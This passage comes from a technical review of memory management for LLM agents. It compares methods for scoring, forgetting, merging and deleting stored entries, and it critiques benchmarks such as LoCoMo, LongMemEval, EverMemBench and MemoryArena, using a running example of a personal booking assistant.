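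Differences in task difficulty can even make more useful entries score lower than less useful ones. For example, a debugging assistant might retrieve an excellent note on database deadlocks only for its hardest bugs. Most of those tasks fail anyway, and the failures lower the note's score. Simsek simulated this with 70 general entries of varying usefulness and 30 specialist entries with a usefulness of 0.85. The agent retrieved specialist entries only for hard tasks, which had a base success rate of 28%, compared with 78% for easy tasks. The rank correlation between score and usefulness was −0.33, so an agent that discarded the lowest-scoring entries would tend to lose its specialist knowledge.

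Counting hard tasks separately raised the correlation to 0.14, which has the right sign but is still far below 0.89. The simulation also supplied the labels "easy" and "hard". A real agent would have to infer them, perhaps by grouping tasks with similar queries or tools.

High-scoring entries might also crowd out the rest. In another simulation, Simsek made entries with higher worth more likely to be chosen, and the correlation stayed at about 0.90. But the preference was probably very weak. If the simulation used the standard formula with its stated setting, an entry with a worth of 0.56 was only about 4% more likely to be chosen than one with 0.44.

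The last experiment used 20 real sentences and an ordinary embedding model. One sentence about Czechoslovakia answered the early questions correctly but was wrong for later questions, which concerned the period after the country split up. The sentence's worth fell from about 0.97 after 100 tasks to 0.40 within the next few hundred, and to 0.17 after 3,000. This is the best evidence that the counters can detect an outdated entry. However, the experiment did not use a working agent. It counted a task as a success if the retrieved sentences contained certain keywords.

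### How a useless entry gains credit

Suppose Maya's assistant has two notes, "Maya is vegetarian" and "Maya asked about parking at the Olive Tree". Both match any query about restaurants, so the assistant retrieves them together for 40 bookings, of which 32 succeed. The diet note prevents unsuitable choices and the parking note does nothing, but both have a worth of 32/40, or 0.80.

To tell them apart, a developer has the assistant retrieve only one of the notes in each of the next 20 bookings. All figures here are invented.

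| | Diet note | Parking note |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved together | 32 of 40 succeed | 32 of 40 succeed |
| Retrieved alone | 8 of 10 succeed | 3 of 10 succeed |
| Total worth | 40/50 = 0.80 | 35/50 = 0.70 |

The parking note still has a worth of 0.70, because the bookings it shared with the other note outweigh the ten in which it appeared alone. The bookings with only one note are far more informative, with success rates of 80% for one note and 30% for the other. However, Maya had several bad bookings while the developer collected this evidence, so a developer should not withhold a note about an allergy in this way.

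Simsek found the same problem in a simulation with a useful entry (0.90) and a nearly useless one (0.05). When the agent always retrieved them together, both scores ended at about 0.49 after 10,000 tasks. When it retrieved the useful entry without the other in 10% of tasks, the scores were still nearly equal, at 0.496 and 0.490. They differed clearly when it did so in about 30% of tasks, though that figure depends on the simulation.

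The useful entry's worth reached 0.546 when the agent always retrieved it alone. Simsek expects more tasks to bring it closer to 0.90, but if the agent retrieved it with seven other entries of average worth, its limit would be about 0.55. The useless entry's reported score of 0.000 is also puzzling, because its worth should have stayed at 0.5 by definition if the agent never retrieved it.

The problem arose in the experiment with real sentences without being set up deliberately. A note on reversing a Python list scored 0.77, and so did a more general note on lists that didn't help with reversal. Similarity search retrieves entries on the same subject together, so the problem is likely to be common in practice.

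### Scores that change during a task

An agent can also revise scores while it works. *Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) organises an agent's record of a long task into goals, smaller goals and actions, and gives each entry a retention score. A successful action gets a high score, and a failed one gets a lower score but can remain as a warning.

At each step, a language model selects entries to put in the prompt. An entry's score falls when the model considers it but doesn't select it, and falls more steeply with each consecutive miss. With an illustrative rate of 0.9, three consecutive misses multiply the score by 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, which leaves 53% of the original. Time alone doesn't lower the score. The system hides whole branches of the task when their combined scores fall too low, but it doesn't delete them.

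Dao and colleagues tested the system with three small models on 127 questions that required research and the use of tools. Average accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 18.1% when the prompt contained the complete history. A version that organised the record in the same way but had no scores reached 16.8%, but it also lacked selection and summaries, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of scoring. The best version without retention scores reached 21.8%. The 6.3-point gap between that version and the full system reflects both the scores and the rules for hiding and reopening branches.

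### Training a model to choose memories

Counters assign a number to each entry. Reinforcement learning can instead train a model to judge which entries will help with a new task, including entries it has never seen. *MemSifter* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model to do this. The model reads a history of up to 128,000 tokens and ranks the ten most useful past sessions. A separate working model then answers the question using only those sessions. An embedding search first removes the least similar sessions from longer histories.

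The reward depends on how much the memories improve the working model's answer. During training, the working model answers each question without any memories, and again with the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 sessions. If *s*ₖ is its score with the top *k* sessions, the reward is

*R* = Σ (*s*ₖ − *s*ⱼ) / log₂(*k* + 1)

Here *j* is the previous number of sessions in the list, starting from 0. Each bracket is the gain from adding the next group of sessions, and the divisor gives less weight to gains from sessions lower in the ranking. The following cases score a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0.

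| What happens to the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong without memories, correct from the top session onwards | 1.00 |
| Wrong until the third session is included | 0.50 |
| Wrong until the tenth session is included | 0.29 |
| Correct with or without memories | 0.00 |
| Correct without memories, wrong from the top session onwards | −1.00 |

The fourth case removes the credit that Memory Worth would give to entries retrieved for easy tasks. The reward also avoids crediting some useless sessions retrieved alongside useful ones, because adding a useless session brings no further gain once a useful one has produced the correct answer. But if two sessions help only together, the one added second gets all of the credit.

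Removing parts of the reward made little difference on LongMemEval. With the full reward, the working model's answers had an F1 score of 33.32. The score was 32.67 without the comparison to an answer given with no memories, and 33.26 without the extra weight for early ranks. The test had only 150 questions, so neither difference is convincing. Tan and colleagues report a large drop when they replaced the reward for outcomes with training on relevance labels.

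They also compared MemSifter with two trained memory managers. MemAgent trains the working model itself to maintain a memory across conversations. Mem-α trains a model to decide when to write memories and how to structure them. The table gives accuracy for two working models and two history lengths on 400 multiple-choice questions from PersonaMem, a benchmark about users' preferences.

| Method | DeepSeek V3.2, 32,000 tokens | DeepSeek V3.2, 128,000 tokens | Qwen3-30B, 32,000 tokens | Qwen3-30B, 128,000 tokens |
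|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 31.50% | 23.75% | 36.00% | 30.50% |
| Mem-α | 37.25% | 25.75% | 34.00% | 28.75% |
| MemAgent | 29.50% | 24.75% | 36.75% | 27.75% |
| MemSifter | 38.50% | 28.00% | 40.50% | 31.25% |

MemSifter did best in every column, but some of its leads were tiny. It beat Mem-α by five questions in the first column and embedding search by three in the last. Each of the trained managers beat embedding search in only two of the four settings. MemSifter also had the advantage of training on 2,303 other PersonaMem questions. Tan and colleagues retrained two competing ranking models on MemSifter's training data, but they say only that they adapted the managers to the benchmark.

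Training took about 96 hours on a machine with eight H200 processors, or 768 processor-hours. It also took about 200,000 calls to the working model, which cost around $40. Tan and colleagues reconstructed the token counts from the bill, and these imply an average input of 1,250 tokens per call. This looks low, given that three sessions from LoCoMo, one of the shorter benchmarks, take about 2,400 tokens.

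MemSifter took about 4 seconds to search a history of 128,000 tokens, compared with 1 second for embedding search. DeepSeek V3.2 took about 50 seconds to read the full history and answer. A trained selector can save time when the alternative is reading everything, but it takes far more resources to build than two counters. Its selections are also harder to correct, because they depend on the model's weights rather than on a number attached to each entry.

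### Who decides whether a task succeeded

All these methods depend on a signal of success. A coding agent can run tests, and a benchmark has known answers. A personal assistant often has only the user's reaction, which can raise the scores of the wrong memories.

Maya, for example, has a rule that the assistant must never pay a deposit without asking her. Whenever the assistant retrieves the rule, it interrupts her with a question. If she approves of 11 out of 20 bookings with an interruption and 18 out of 20 without one, the rule's worth is 0.55, while an entry that the assistant uses only for uninterrupted bookings gets 0.90. The system would then demote the rule, even though the rule did what Maya wanted. The harm from ignoring it, such as a lost deposit, might appear only weeks after the system had recorded the booking as a success.

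A simple count of successes also ignores how serious a failure is. Booking a table at the wrong time and serving peanuts to someone with an allergy each count as one failure. If a note about the allergy prevents one dangerous meal in 200, it raises the success rate by only half a percentage point, and few users would report that a meal was safe.

Many developers use another language model as the judge. Random mistakes by a judge mostly slow learning down. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, regardless of the entry. Entries with true success rates of 90% and 30% would appear to succeed 74% and 38% of the time. Their order is still correct, but the gap is smaller, so the system needs more tasks to detect the difference.

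Systematic mistakes by the judge are worse, because they can put entries in the wrong order, and more data will only make that order look more certain. Suppose one entry leads to success 60% of the time and the judge assesses every outcome correctly. Another leads to success 50% of the time, but it makes the answers sound so confident that the judge also approves half of the failures. The second entry appears to lead to success 75% of the time, so it ranks higher. Dao and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own system, where misleading information can keep a high score if it contributes to actions that only appear successful.

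Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. When Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers on LongMemEval, the same search scored 25.4% with the recency bonus and 24.8% without it. With GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 28.6% with the bonus and 28.8% without it. These differences amount to three questions and one question out of 500, so they don't establish a winner. But switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised the scores of all four basic search methods by 3 to 4 percentage points, more than the gap between the best and worst of them under either judge.

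A fixed threshold such as 0.40 could classify the same entry differently after a developer changes the judge. Separate counters for test results, user approval and model verdicts would make such a shift visible. Explicit user instructions need stronger protection, and a low score alone shouldn't be enough to demote them.

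## Merging, replacing and forgetting memories

When Maya tells her assistant in May that she has moved to York, the assistant can deal with the old entry, "Maya lives in Leeds", in four ways. They differ in how easily someone can reverse a mistake.

| Operation | What happens to the Leeds entry | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower its rank | It stays in the store but needs a closer match to reach the prompt | Raise the score |
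| Mark it as replaced | Ordinary searches skip it, and a link points to the York entry | Remove the mark |
| Merge it | A new entry, "Maya moved from Leeds to York on 12 May", takes its place | Restore the original, if the system archived it |
| Delete it | The text and its embedding leave the store | Recover a backup or ask Maya again |

*When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* (2026) points out that once a system has deleted an entry, no retrieval method can bring it back from the store. The paper focuses on entries that an answer depends on but that don't resemble the question. For example, if the Olive Tree restaurant is upstairs in the old mill, the entry "The old mill has no lift" matters to someone who asks whether a wheelchair user can eat there. The paper proposes protecting entries that other entries depend on, but its experiments supplied those links in advance.

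### Forgetting by time and use

The simplest forgetting rule removes the oldest entry when the store is full, without examining its content. Many designers instead borrow from Hermann Ebbinghaus, the nineteenth-century psychologist who measured how quickly people forget. *MemoryBank* (2023), a memory for AI companions, uses his curve in this form:

*R* = e^(−*t*/*S*)

*R* is the entry's retention, *t* is the time since its last use and *S* is its strength. Strength starts at 1. Each time the system retrieves the entry, *S* rises by 1 and *t* resets to zero. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a version that counts *t* in days and deletes entries whose retention falls below a threshold.

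Suppose Maya's assistant applies this rule on 1 June with a threshold of 0.1. The usage figures are invented.

| Entry | Uses | Days since last use | *S* | *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana can't eat shellfish | 1 | 90 | 2 | below 0.001 | Deleted |
| Never pay a deposit without asking | 4 | 20 | 5 | 0.02 | Deleted |
| Maya lives in Leeds | 9 | 17 | 10 | 0.18 | Kept |
| The Olive Tree closes at 11 pm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | Kept |

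The assistant deletes two restrictions and keeps an outdated address. With this threshold, an entry survives about 2.3 × *S* days without use, so a new entry lasts a little over two days. An entry would need 158 earlier uses to survive a year without use. A lower threshold would keep every entry longer, but the assistant would still delete the shellfish restriction first. MemoryBank uses forgetting to make a companion seem more natural, a goal that matters less for an assistant that books meals. The tests of the embedded companion didn't simulate the passage of time, so they give no evidence about the rule's effects.

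A rule based only on frequency would delete the closing time first and the shellfish restriction second. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) combines the two approaches by making strength depend on the logarithm of the number of uses, along with importance, confirmations and emotion. Because of the logarithm, going from 9 uses to 99 adds only as much strength as going from none to 9. As retention falls, entries move from active to warm, cold, archived and finally forgotten. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another variation, the Weibull curve, whose extra parameter can make forgetting start quickly or slowly.

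*FadeMem* (2026) adjusts how fast each entry decays based on its relevance and how often it is used, and reports a 45% reduction in storage. The system also merges entries and resolves conflicts, so decay alone may not account for the reduction.

### Combined scores under a size limit

Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, tested eviction on records from a customer service assistant at China Mobile. The store could hold only 70% of the records, and the program removed those with the lowest scores first:

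score = 0.4*Q* + 0.3*B* + 0.2*T* + 0.1*K*

*Q* is the quality of the content and *B* is its value to the business, each scored up to 3 points. *T* measures how current the record is and how often it is used. *K* is a penalty of −10 for dangerous content and −2 for sensitive personal data.

The weights make the privacy penalty very small. Without *T*, a detailed and valuable record that contains a phone number scores 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.9. A harmless record of someone opening a menu page scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the program should delete the menu record first. On data from 31 provinces, the system did keep 52.8% of the sensitive records. It removed all 1,000 dangerous records, which the researchers had added from a public dataset of harmful content.

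Average query time fell from 11.1 to 8.4 seconds, but the system lost 28.8% of the records classed as important and only 0.2% of those classed as low-quality, the opposite of the pattern the formula should have produced. Gu and colleagues describe the loss of important records as a trade-off and don't explain why the low-quality ones survived. A builder who uses a combined score should therefore check what it deletes in each category, because this kind of failure may not show up in an average.

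*Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) scored the nodes of a memory graph by recency, frequency of use, number of links and age. Removing nodes that scored below 0.10 shrank a graph of 27,021 nodes by 9.8%. The share of answers that a model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study didn't compare this with removing the same number of nodes at random, so the result doesn't establish that the score is a good way to choose which nodes to remove.

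### How MEMOIR assigns credit

*MEMOIR* revises importance after each answer. Memory Worth gives credit to every entry retrieved for a successful task, whereas MEMOIR estimates which entries supported the answer by comparing their words:

credit = distinct words shared by the entry and the answer / distinct words in the entry

new importance = old importance + 0.3 × credit / (rank + 1)

Importance can't exceed 1. Suppose the assistant retrieves "Maya moved to York on 12 May" at rank 1 and answers "Maya lives in York". The answer contains two of the entry's seven words, so the credit is 0.29 and importance rises by 0.3 × 0.29 / 2 = 0.04. A note about parking retrieved at the same time would gain little or nothing.

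Matching words is fast and needs no extra model call, but it misses paraphrases and can undervalue numbers. It also works better for facts than for restrictions. The entry "Ana can't eat shellfish" might lead the assistant to suggest mushroom risotto in a reply that shares no words with the entry. To reduce the risk of crediting entries for wrong answers, MEMOIR updates importance only when the model gave its own answer an average probability of at least 0.80 per token. A confident wrong answer can still raise the importance of the entry that caused it.

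When MEMOIR ranks entries, it multiplies each entry's similarity to the query by a factor that grows with importance. A top importance score can roughly double a matching entry's contribution, but has no effect on an entry with a similarity of zero. The generative agents' formula instead adds importance to the score regardless of how well the entry matches the query.

Entries that the agent never retrieves can't earn credit, however useful they are. MEMOIR therefore gives rarely shown entries a bonus:

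bonus = 0.05 × √(ln(1 + *t*) / (1 + *n*))

Here *t* is the number of queries so far and *n* is the number of times the system has retrieved the entry. After 1,000 queries, the bonus is 0.13 for an entry never retrieved, 0.04 for one retrieved 9 times and 0.01 for one retrieved 99 times. The first retrieval reduces an entry's bonus by about 30%, whether or not the entry turns out to be useful.

On 1,905 questions from LoCoMo, MEMOIR's complete retrieval system had an evidence recall 11.92 percentage points higher than cosine similarity alone. Evidence recall is the share of the entries needed for an answer that appear among the top five results. Feedback on importance accounted for only 1.50 points of this gain, and the rest came from other parts of the system, such as word matching. The table compares several kinds of feedback with the same system without credit or bonus, which had a recall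 of 58.82%.

| Feedback | Change in evidence recall |
|---|---|
| Credit without the bonus | +0.42 |
| Credit and bonus, after every answer | +1.13 |
| Credit and bonus, after confident answers only | +1.50 |
| Credit and bonus, using the benchmark's correct answers | +1.84 |

Credit without the bonus did not produce a statistically significant gain. The researchers don't report results for the bonus alone, so it might account for much of the improvement. The gain was larger on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Feedback after confident answers added 7.17 points on these questions.

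Better evidence recall also didn't make MEMOIR the most accurate system. With GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, it answered 41.2% of LoCoMo questions correctly, compared with 54.7% for Mem0. MEMOIR's advantage is that it writes an entry in about 7 milliseconds without calling a language model.

### Merging with a panel of judges

After every eight queries, MEMOIR looks for groups of entries that are similar or have often earned credit together. A language model writes a shorter replacement for each group, which must pass three tests:

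- At least two of three judges must find that it preserves all the facts. The judges are one small language model with three different prompts. One prompt asks for a strict comparison, another for a fact-by-fact checklist, and the last tells the model to hunt for a lost detail.
- It must retain at least 45% of the originals' content words, counting repetitions, so that a search can still find it.
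- It must be no more than 90% as long as the originals combined.

If the group contains an entry with an importance of 0.3 or more, the judges must be unanimous. The merged entry inherits the highest importance and retrieval count in the group, so it doesn't receive the bonus for new entries. MEMOIR archives the originals in case someone needs to reverse the merge.

A merger of greetings and small talk won two of the three votes but failed the word test, because it kept only 28% of the content words. The voting rule still allows two judges to outvote one who finds a missing fact, unless an important entry is involved.

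In a separate audit, a different model found no lost facts in 100 merges approved by the judges, but found losses in 18 of 100 merges made without them. With only 100 approved merges checked, their true loss rate could still be nearly 3%. The researchers also checked 1,120 questions that the system could answer before merging. Three became unanswerable after the approved merges and 24 after the unapproved ones, so merging can do harm that an audit of the text doesn't catch.

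The 100 approved merges shortened the active store by only 1.42%, from 163,680 tokens to 161,356. Total storage didn't shrink, because the originals stayed in the archive. Evidence recall changed from 58.82% to 59.08%. The experiment supports using the judges as a safety check, but gives little reason to merge memories when a store contains few repetitions. The final paper lacks the merge log and detailed audit records that others would need to reproduce these figures.

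### What pruning and decay cost

MEMOIR also tested deleting entries by estimated usefulness. The auditing model found that evidence was lost in 63.6% of 404 deletions with one method and 83.9% of 174 with another. Deleting by recency lost evidence less often, in 3 of 28 cases, but that sample is very small.

These rates overstate the effect on the benchmark's questions. In a more aggressive run, which combined pruning with judge-free merging, the auditor found losses in 385 of 615 operations, but only 65 of the 1,120 answerable questions became unanswerable, and overall evidence recall rose slightly, to 59.52%. Most of the deleted details evidently didn't matter to those questions, though a user's future questions are harder to predict.

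Letting importance fade also lowered recall on multi-hop questions, which depend on several facts. Weibull decay lowered overall recall by only 0.28 points but multi-hop recall by 5.92. Two other restraints had similar effects. Requiring an entry to earn credit repeatedly before it counted lowered multi-hop recall by 4.60 points, and limiting the number of entries with credit lowered it by 5.26. A multi-hop answer may depend on a fact that has gone unused for ten sessions, so a rule that penalises disuse can remove a fact the answer needs while leaving most other answers unaffected.

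MEMOIR never lowers an entry's importance, and handles outdated facts by replacing them. It looks for pairs of entries with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 and wording that suggests a conflict. If two of three judges agree that the newer entry replaces the older one, the system hides the older entry but doesn't delete it. The newer entry receives at least half of the older one's importance. In a preliminary test, 24 replacements prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated facts. The initial search could miss an update with no obvious sign of conflict, which would leave both facts active.

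### What forgetting can gain

Saving storage is a weak reason for one person's assistant to forget. An embedding of 768 numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, so 50 new entries a day would add only about 56 megabytes a year. A service with millions of users has a stronger reason, since every search and backup also costs money. But interference can occur even in a small store, when similar entries compete for the few places in the prompt.

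*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) measures an entry's interference by adding up its similarities to other entries, with a weight of 0.6 for newer entries and 0.4 for older ones. The system forgets entries with high interference and low value. It also removes near-duplicates and can reduce an entry in stages from a full record to a tombstone, which preserves only the fact that a memory existed.

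They compared nine configurations on LongMemEval, where each question comes with a history of about 50 chat sessions. The baseline searched the raw conversation. In the table below, reconsolidation means updating a retrieved memory with new information, and a token target is a limit on the size of the memory store.

| Configuration | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | 78.4% | 74.8–82.0 |
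| Remove duplicates | 76.8% | 73.0–80.4 |
| Remove duplicates, 25,000-token target | 76.8% | 73.2–80.4 |
| Remove duplicates, 50,000-token target | 76.2% | 72.6–79.8 |
| Remove duplicates, with reconsolidation | 75.8% | 72.0–79.6 |
| Remove duplicates, with graph search | 74.8% | 71.0–78.6 |
| 10,000-token target | 57.0% | 52.8–61.4 |
| Aggressive merging | 48.4% | 44.0–52.8 |
| Aggressive merging, with reconsolidation | 48.8% | 44.4–53.4 |

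No configuration did better than the raw conversation. Kerestecioglu and colleagues call the moderate versions non-destructive because their intervals overlap the baseline's, but overlapping intervals don't establish that two methods are equally good. Removing duplicates lowered accuracy on questions spanning several sessions from 67.7% to 61.7%. It raised accuracy on questions about preferences from 56.7% to 70.0%, though there were only 30 of these. Aggressive merging lowered accuracy most on questions about what the assistant had said, from 94.6% to 39.3%. Summaries of whole groups of messages had left out the specific details.

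The researchers then increased each history to 475 sessions. Searching the raw conversation gave 71.2% accuracy. The version with forgetting scored 70.1% with room for 200,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell as the store shrank, to 65.6% with 115,000, 49.2% with 50,000 and 38.8% with 25,000.

Forgetting looked much better on 120,000 events from the public issue tracker of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The system reduced the store by 58%, and 97.2% of the events it kept proved relevant to later activity, compared with 75.4% when it kept everything. However, this measure doesn't count useful events that the system deleted, so a store with a single event would score 100% if that event was relevant.

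The amount of repetition probably explains much of the difference. An issue tracker records many nearly identical events, whereas the conversations in LongMemEval contain few duplicates. A builder can check a sample of the agent's records for repetition before choosing a rule. The right similarity threshold also depends on the embedding model. Kerestecioglu and colleagues treated entries above 0.559 as near-duplicates. Rusu and colleagues used another model and required 0.92. They chose a strict threshold because their system can't undo a merge of two different people or places, while a missed duplicate only wastes space.

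### Separating what is stored from what is used

An old fact can be wrong for one question and necessary for another. If Maya has moved from Leeds to York since April, an agent should send her parcel to York but answer "Leeds" when asked where she lived in April. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) present RD-Forget, a system that keeps the full history and chooses which facts to use for each question. A language model reads the history, extracts the relevant facts and assigns each one to a slot. A slot identifies a subject, a relation and a scope, so Maya's home and Ana's home belong in different slots.

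When two facts compete for the same slot, RD-Forget hides the older one when answering questions about the present, but can still retrieve it for questions about the past. The system also keeps facts that form a chain, such as a person's employer and the city where that employer is based. Replacing the employer removes the competing fact but keeps the fact about the city.

Li and Li tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives accuracy on 86 LoCoMo questions, 78 questions about updated facts, and 100 questions that require combining facts and resolving conflicts between them.

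| Version | LoCoMo | Updated facts | Conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.86% | 93.59% | 74.00% |
| Old facts remain active | 68.60% | 60.26% | 51.00% |
| Facts chosen without seeing the question | 77.91% | 82.05% | 56.00% |
| No slots | 86.05% | 89.74% | 64.00% |
| Hidden facts can't return | 88.37% | 91.03% | 65.00% |
| No instruction to preserve chains | 87.21% | 89.74% | 71.00% |

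Leaving old facts active hurt accuracy the most, with 26 more wrong answers among the 78 questions about updates. But this version presented old and new facts as equally current, so it doesn't show whether hiding an outdated fact works better than showing it with a clear "replaced" label.

The test conditions also helped RD-Forget. For the questions about updates, the benchmark supplied only the relevant sessions, so the system didn't have to find them in a long history. The same model family selected the facts, wrote the answers and judged the results on two of the three sets. Li and Li compared RD-Forget with two systems that accumulate lessons from experience, but not with a model that read the raw sessions directly. RD-Forget also rereads the history for every question, which takes a lot of computation, and the limit of 2,048 tokens applied only to the facts selected for the final answer.

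Even so, these results and the losses from pruning in MEMOIR suggest that when a fact changes, the system should usually keep the old version, record what replaced it and ignore the old version when answering questions about the present.

### When deletion is justified

That default fails when keeping the information is dangerous. An archived payment card number can still leak, even if the agent never retrieves it. Deletion is also justified when the user requests it, permission to hold the data has expired, or a retention limit applies. In these cases the agent should fail a recall test on the deleted fact, because a correct answer would mean the deletion had failed.

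The system then has to remove every usable copy, including those in summaries and merged entries. MEMOIR's archive of originals makes a bad merge reversible, but it also keeps a secret after the system removes it from the active store. A tombstone can record the deletion, but it should not include the deleted text or a revealing title such as "Maya's medical diagnosis".

An instruction planted by an attacker also has to be removed from the agent's memory, because a later query might retrieve it even if it has a low rank. If investigators need the text, the developer can keep a copy where the agent can't read it.

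A strict size limit, such as the storage on a small device, can also make deletion necessary. The safest entries to delete are exact duplicates and those with a known end date, such as "Ana is staying until Sunday". If deleting these doesn't free enough space, a combined score can rank the remaining entries, but the developer should exempt dietary restrictions and the user's standing instructions. Maya's rule about deposits takes up only a few words, and deleting it could cost her money.

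## Testing whether an agent uses what it remembers

Storing Maya's rule about deposits helps her only if her assistant follows it. When she says "Book the Olive Tree for six on Saturday", she doesn't mention deposits, so the assistant has to find the rule and apply it on its own. Most memory benchmarks test the easier task of answering a direct question, such as "What did Maya say about deposits?"

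### What the main benchmarks ask

LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM all test systems with questions about past conversations. LoCoMo's conversations run to about 300 turns over as many as 35 sessions. LongMemEval includes questions about facts that changed and questions whose answers aren't in the history, for which the system should say that it doesn't know. BEAM has 2,000 questions on ten abilities, such as resolving contradictions, with histories of up to 10 million tokens. A language model usually judges the answers.

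*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EverMemBench, a benchmark that simulates a year of group chats in a company with 170 employees. Its 2,400 questions cover nine tasks. A language model grades the answers to questions about facts. The other questions are multiple choice and ask, for example, who should own a change to a shared database or how a particular colleague would word an update.

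*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory through agents' actions. It gives agents 701 tasks, each divided into sessions that depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in the next. Other tasks involve planning group trips, searching the web, and solving problems in mathematics and physics. The main measure is the share of tasks in which the final step, or the complete plan, is correct.

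The table gives a high published score for each benchmark, though not necessarily the highest. The reader model is the language model that answers using what the memory returns. BRIDGE is a deliberately simple memory that Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built for *RAG in a Trenchcoat*.

| Benchmark | High published score | Memory | Reader model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (86 questions) | 91.86% | RD-Forget | GPT-5.6-Luna |
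| LongMemEval-S (about 110,000 tokens per history) | 90.9% | BRIDGE | Gemini 3 Flash |
| BEAM (100,000 tokens per history) | 0.496 out of 1 | BRIDGE | Gemini 3 Flash |
| EverMemBench | 72.61% | None; the reader gets the full history | Gemini 3 Flash |
| MemoryArena | 20% | Embedding search | GPT-5-mini |

*RippleMem* (2026) reports the best results among the systems it compared on seven of EverMemBench's nine tasks, all except matching a colleague's style and skills.

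### What the scores can hide

A good score may come from the model answering the questions rather than from its memory system. LoCoMo's conversations fit in a modern context window, so a capable model can answer many of the questions by reading the conversations in full. On EverMemBench, a memory system called MemOS helped two weaker models and harmed a stronger one.

| Reader | Full history | With MemOS |
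|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.44% | 42.55% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40.18% | 42.44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.61% | 59.27% |

Gemini 3 Flash could use evidence that MemOS left out, but reading the full history took about a million tokens per question, compared with a few thousand for the memory systems.

Hu, Chen and colleagues also gave each reader the exact passages that contained the evidence. On questions that require combining messages from several groups, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 2.41% to 97.99%, so its main problem had been finding the evidence. Questions about how long something took remained hard. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 45.00% to 54.33% on these, because the passages contained several dates that could mark the start or end of an event. (The paper's abstract says that accuracy on combined questions was 26% even with the evidence supplied. Its results show that this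 was Gemini 3 Flash's score with the full history, and that it reached 88.37% with the evidence.)

Averages hide such differences. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) warns that each of EverMemBench's three combined scores mixes several skills. With the full history, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 31% on factual questions, but its scores on the three kinds of factual question were 83.57%, 2.41% and 7.00%.

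Other faults are in the scoring and labels. BEAM's original measure for event ordering gives even the correct answers only about 0.7 out of 1. On LongMemEval, some memory systems score higher than a reader given only the sessions labeled as evidence. Liu and colleagues explain that those sessions don't always contain all the information needed to answer the question.

A system's name can also be misleading. MemPalace, which arranges memories in virtual rooms and halls, claimed the highest published retrieval score on LongMemEval, 96.6%. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, independent analysis found that the score came from an ordinary embedding search over the original text, and that turning on the palace structure lowered it.

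MemoryArena's 20% is an average over five kinds of task, so its 20 physics problems count as much as its 270 trips. If every task counted equally, the success rate would be about 10% for embedding search and 11% for BM25, which matches words, reversing their order. In web search, success depends only on the last step. BM25 succeeded in 28% of those tasks while completing only 9% of the steps on average, so an agent can pass without solving the earlier steps it was supposed to remember.

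MemoryArena's main results don't include the fall from over 80% to about 45% that Du's survey attributes to the benchmark. GPT-5-mini, which the paper calls GPT-5.1-mini in places, averaged 16% with a long context, 12% to 14% with dedicated memory systems, and 17% to 20% with retrieval-augmented generation. No method completed a group trip.

The choice of agent model can nearly eliminate score differences between memory methods. In *MemoryArena*, partial-credit scores for travel planning ranged from 0% to 52% across methods. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, every method scored between 2.6% and 4.0%. For similar reasons, *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) doesn't use published scores from a different model and protocol as baselines.

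### Fixing the context budget

Memory systems also differ in how much text they return to the model that answers the questions. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* tested this with 66 questions about 81 research papers. The researchers ran each system with its usual settings, then adjusted it to return about 30,000 characters, or roughly 7,500 tokens. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers for the four systems below, and another model scored them out of 10. Simple RAG searches short pieces of the papers by embedding, and Theoria is the researchers' own system.

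| System | Score, usual settings | Characters returned | Score, 30,000 target | Characters returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 8.04 | 2,552,000 | 5.27 | 59,000 |
| Simple RAG | 7.22 | 21,000 | 7.25 | 31,000 |
| Theoria | 6.82 | 29,000 | 7.19 | 41,000 |
| Mem0 | 5.65 | 6,000 | 6.97 | 32,000 |

With its usual settings, Graphiti won by returning whole papers, and Mem0 looked weak mainly because it returned so little. Once the systems returned closer amounts of text, Simple RAG, Theoria and Mem0 were statistically tied. But this comparison is unfair to Graphiti because, to meet the target, the researchers turned off its access to the original papers and left only the short facts in its graph. The result shows those facts were a poor substitute for the papers, but not how Graphiti would do with 30,000 well-chosen characters of original text.

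A larger budget can also lower the score. On one question, Theoria scored 9.5 with the 30,000-character target but 4.5 with a 50,000-character target, because the extra text included a similar paper that the reader confused with the right one.

Small differences in these scores don't reliably show which answer people prefer. People compared 112 pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. When they preferred one answer and the judge's scores were less than 2 points apart, the judge agreed with them in only 11 of 22 cases. When the gap was 4 points or more, it agreed in all 29. A comparison therefore shouldn't rest on a fraction of a point, and it should also report how much text each system returned.

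### BRIDGE: a deliberately simple memory

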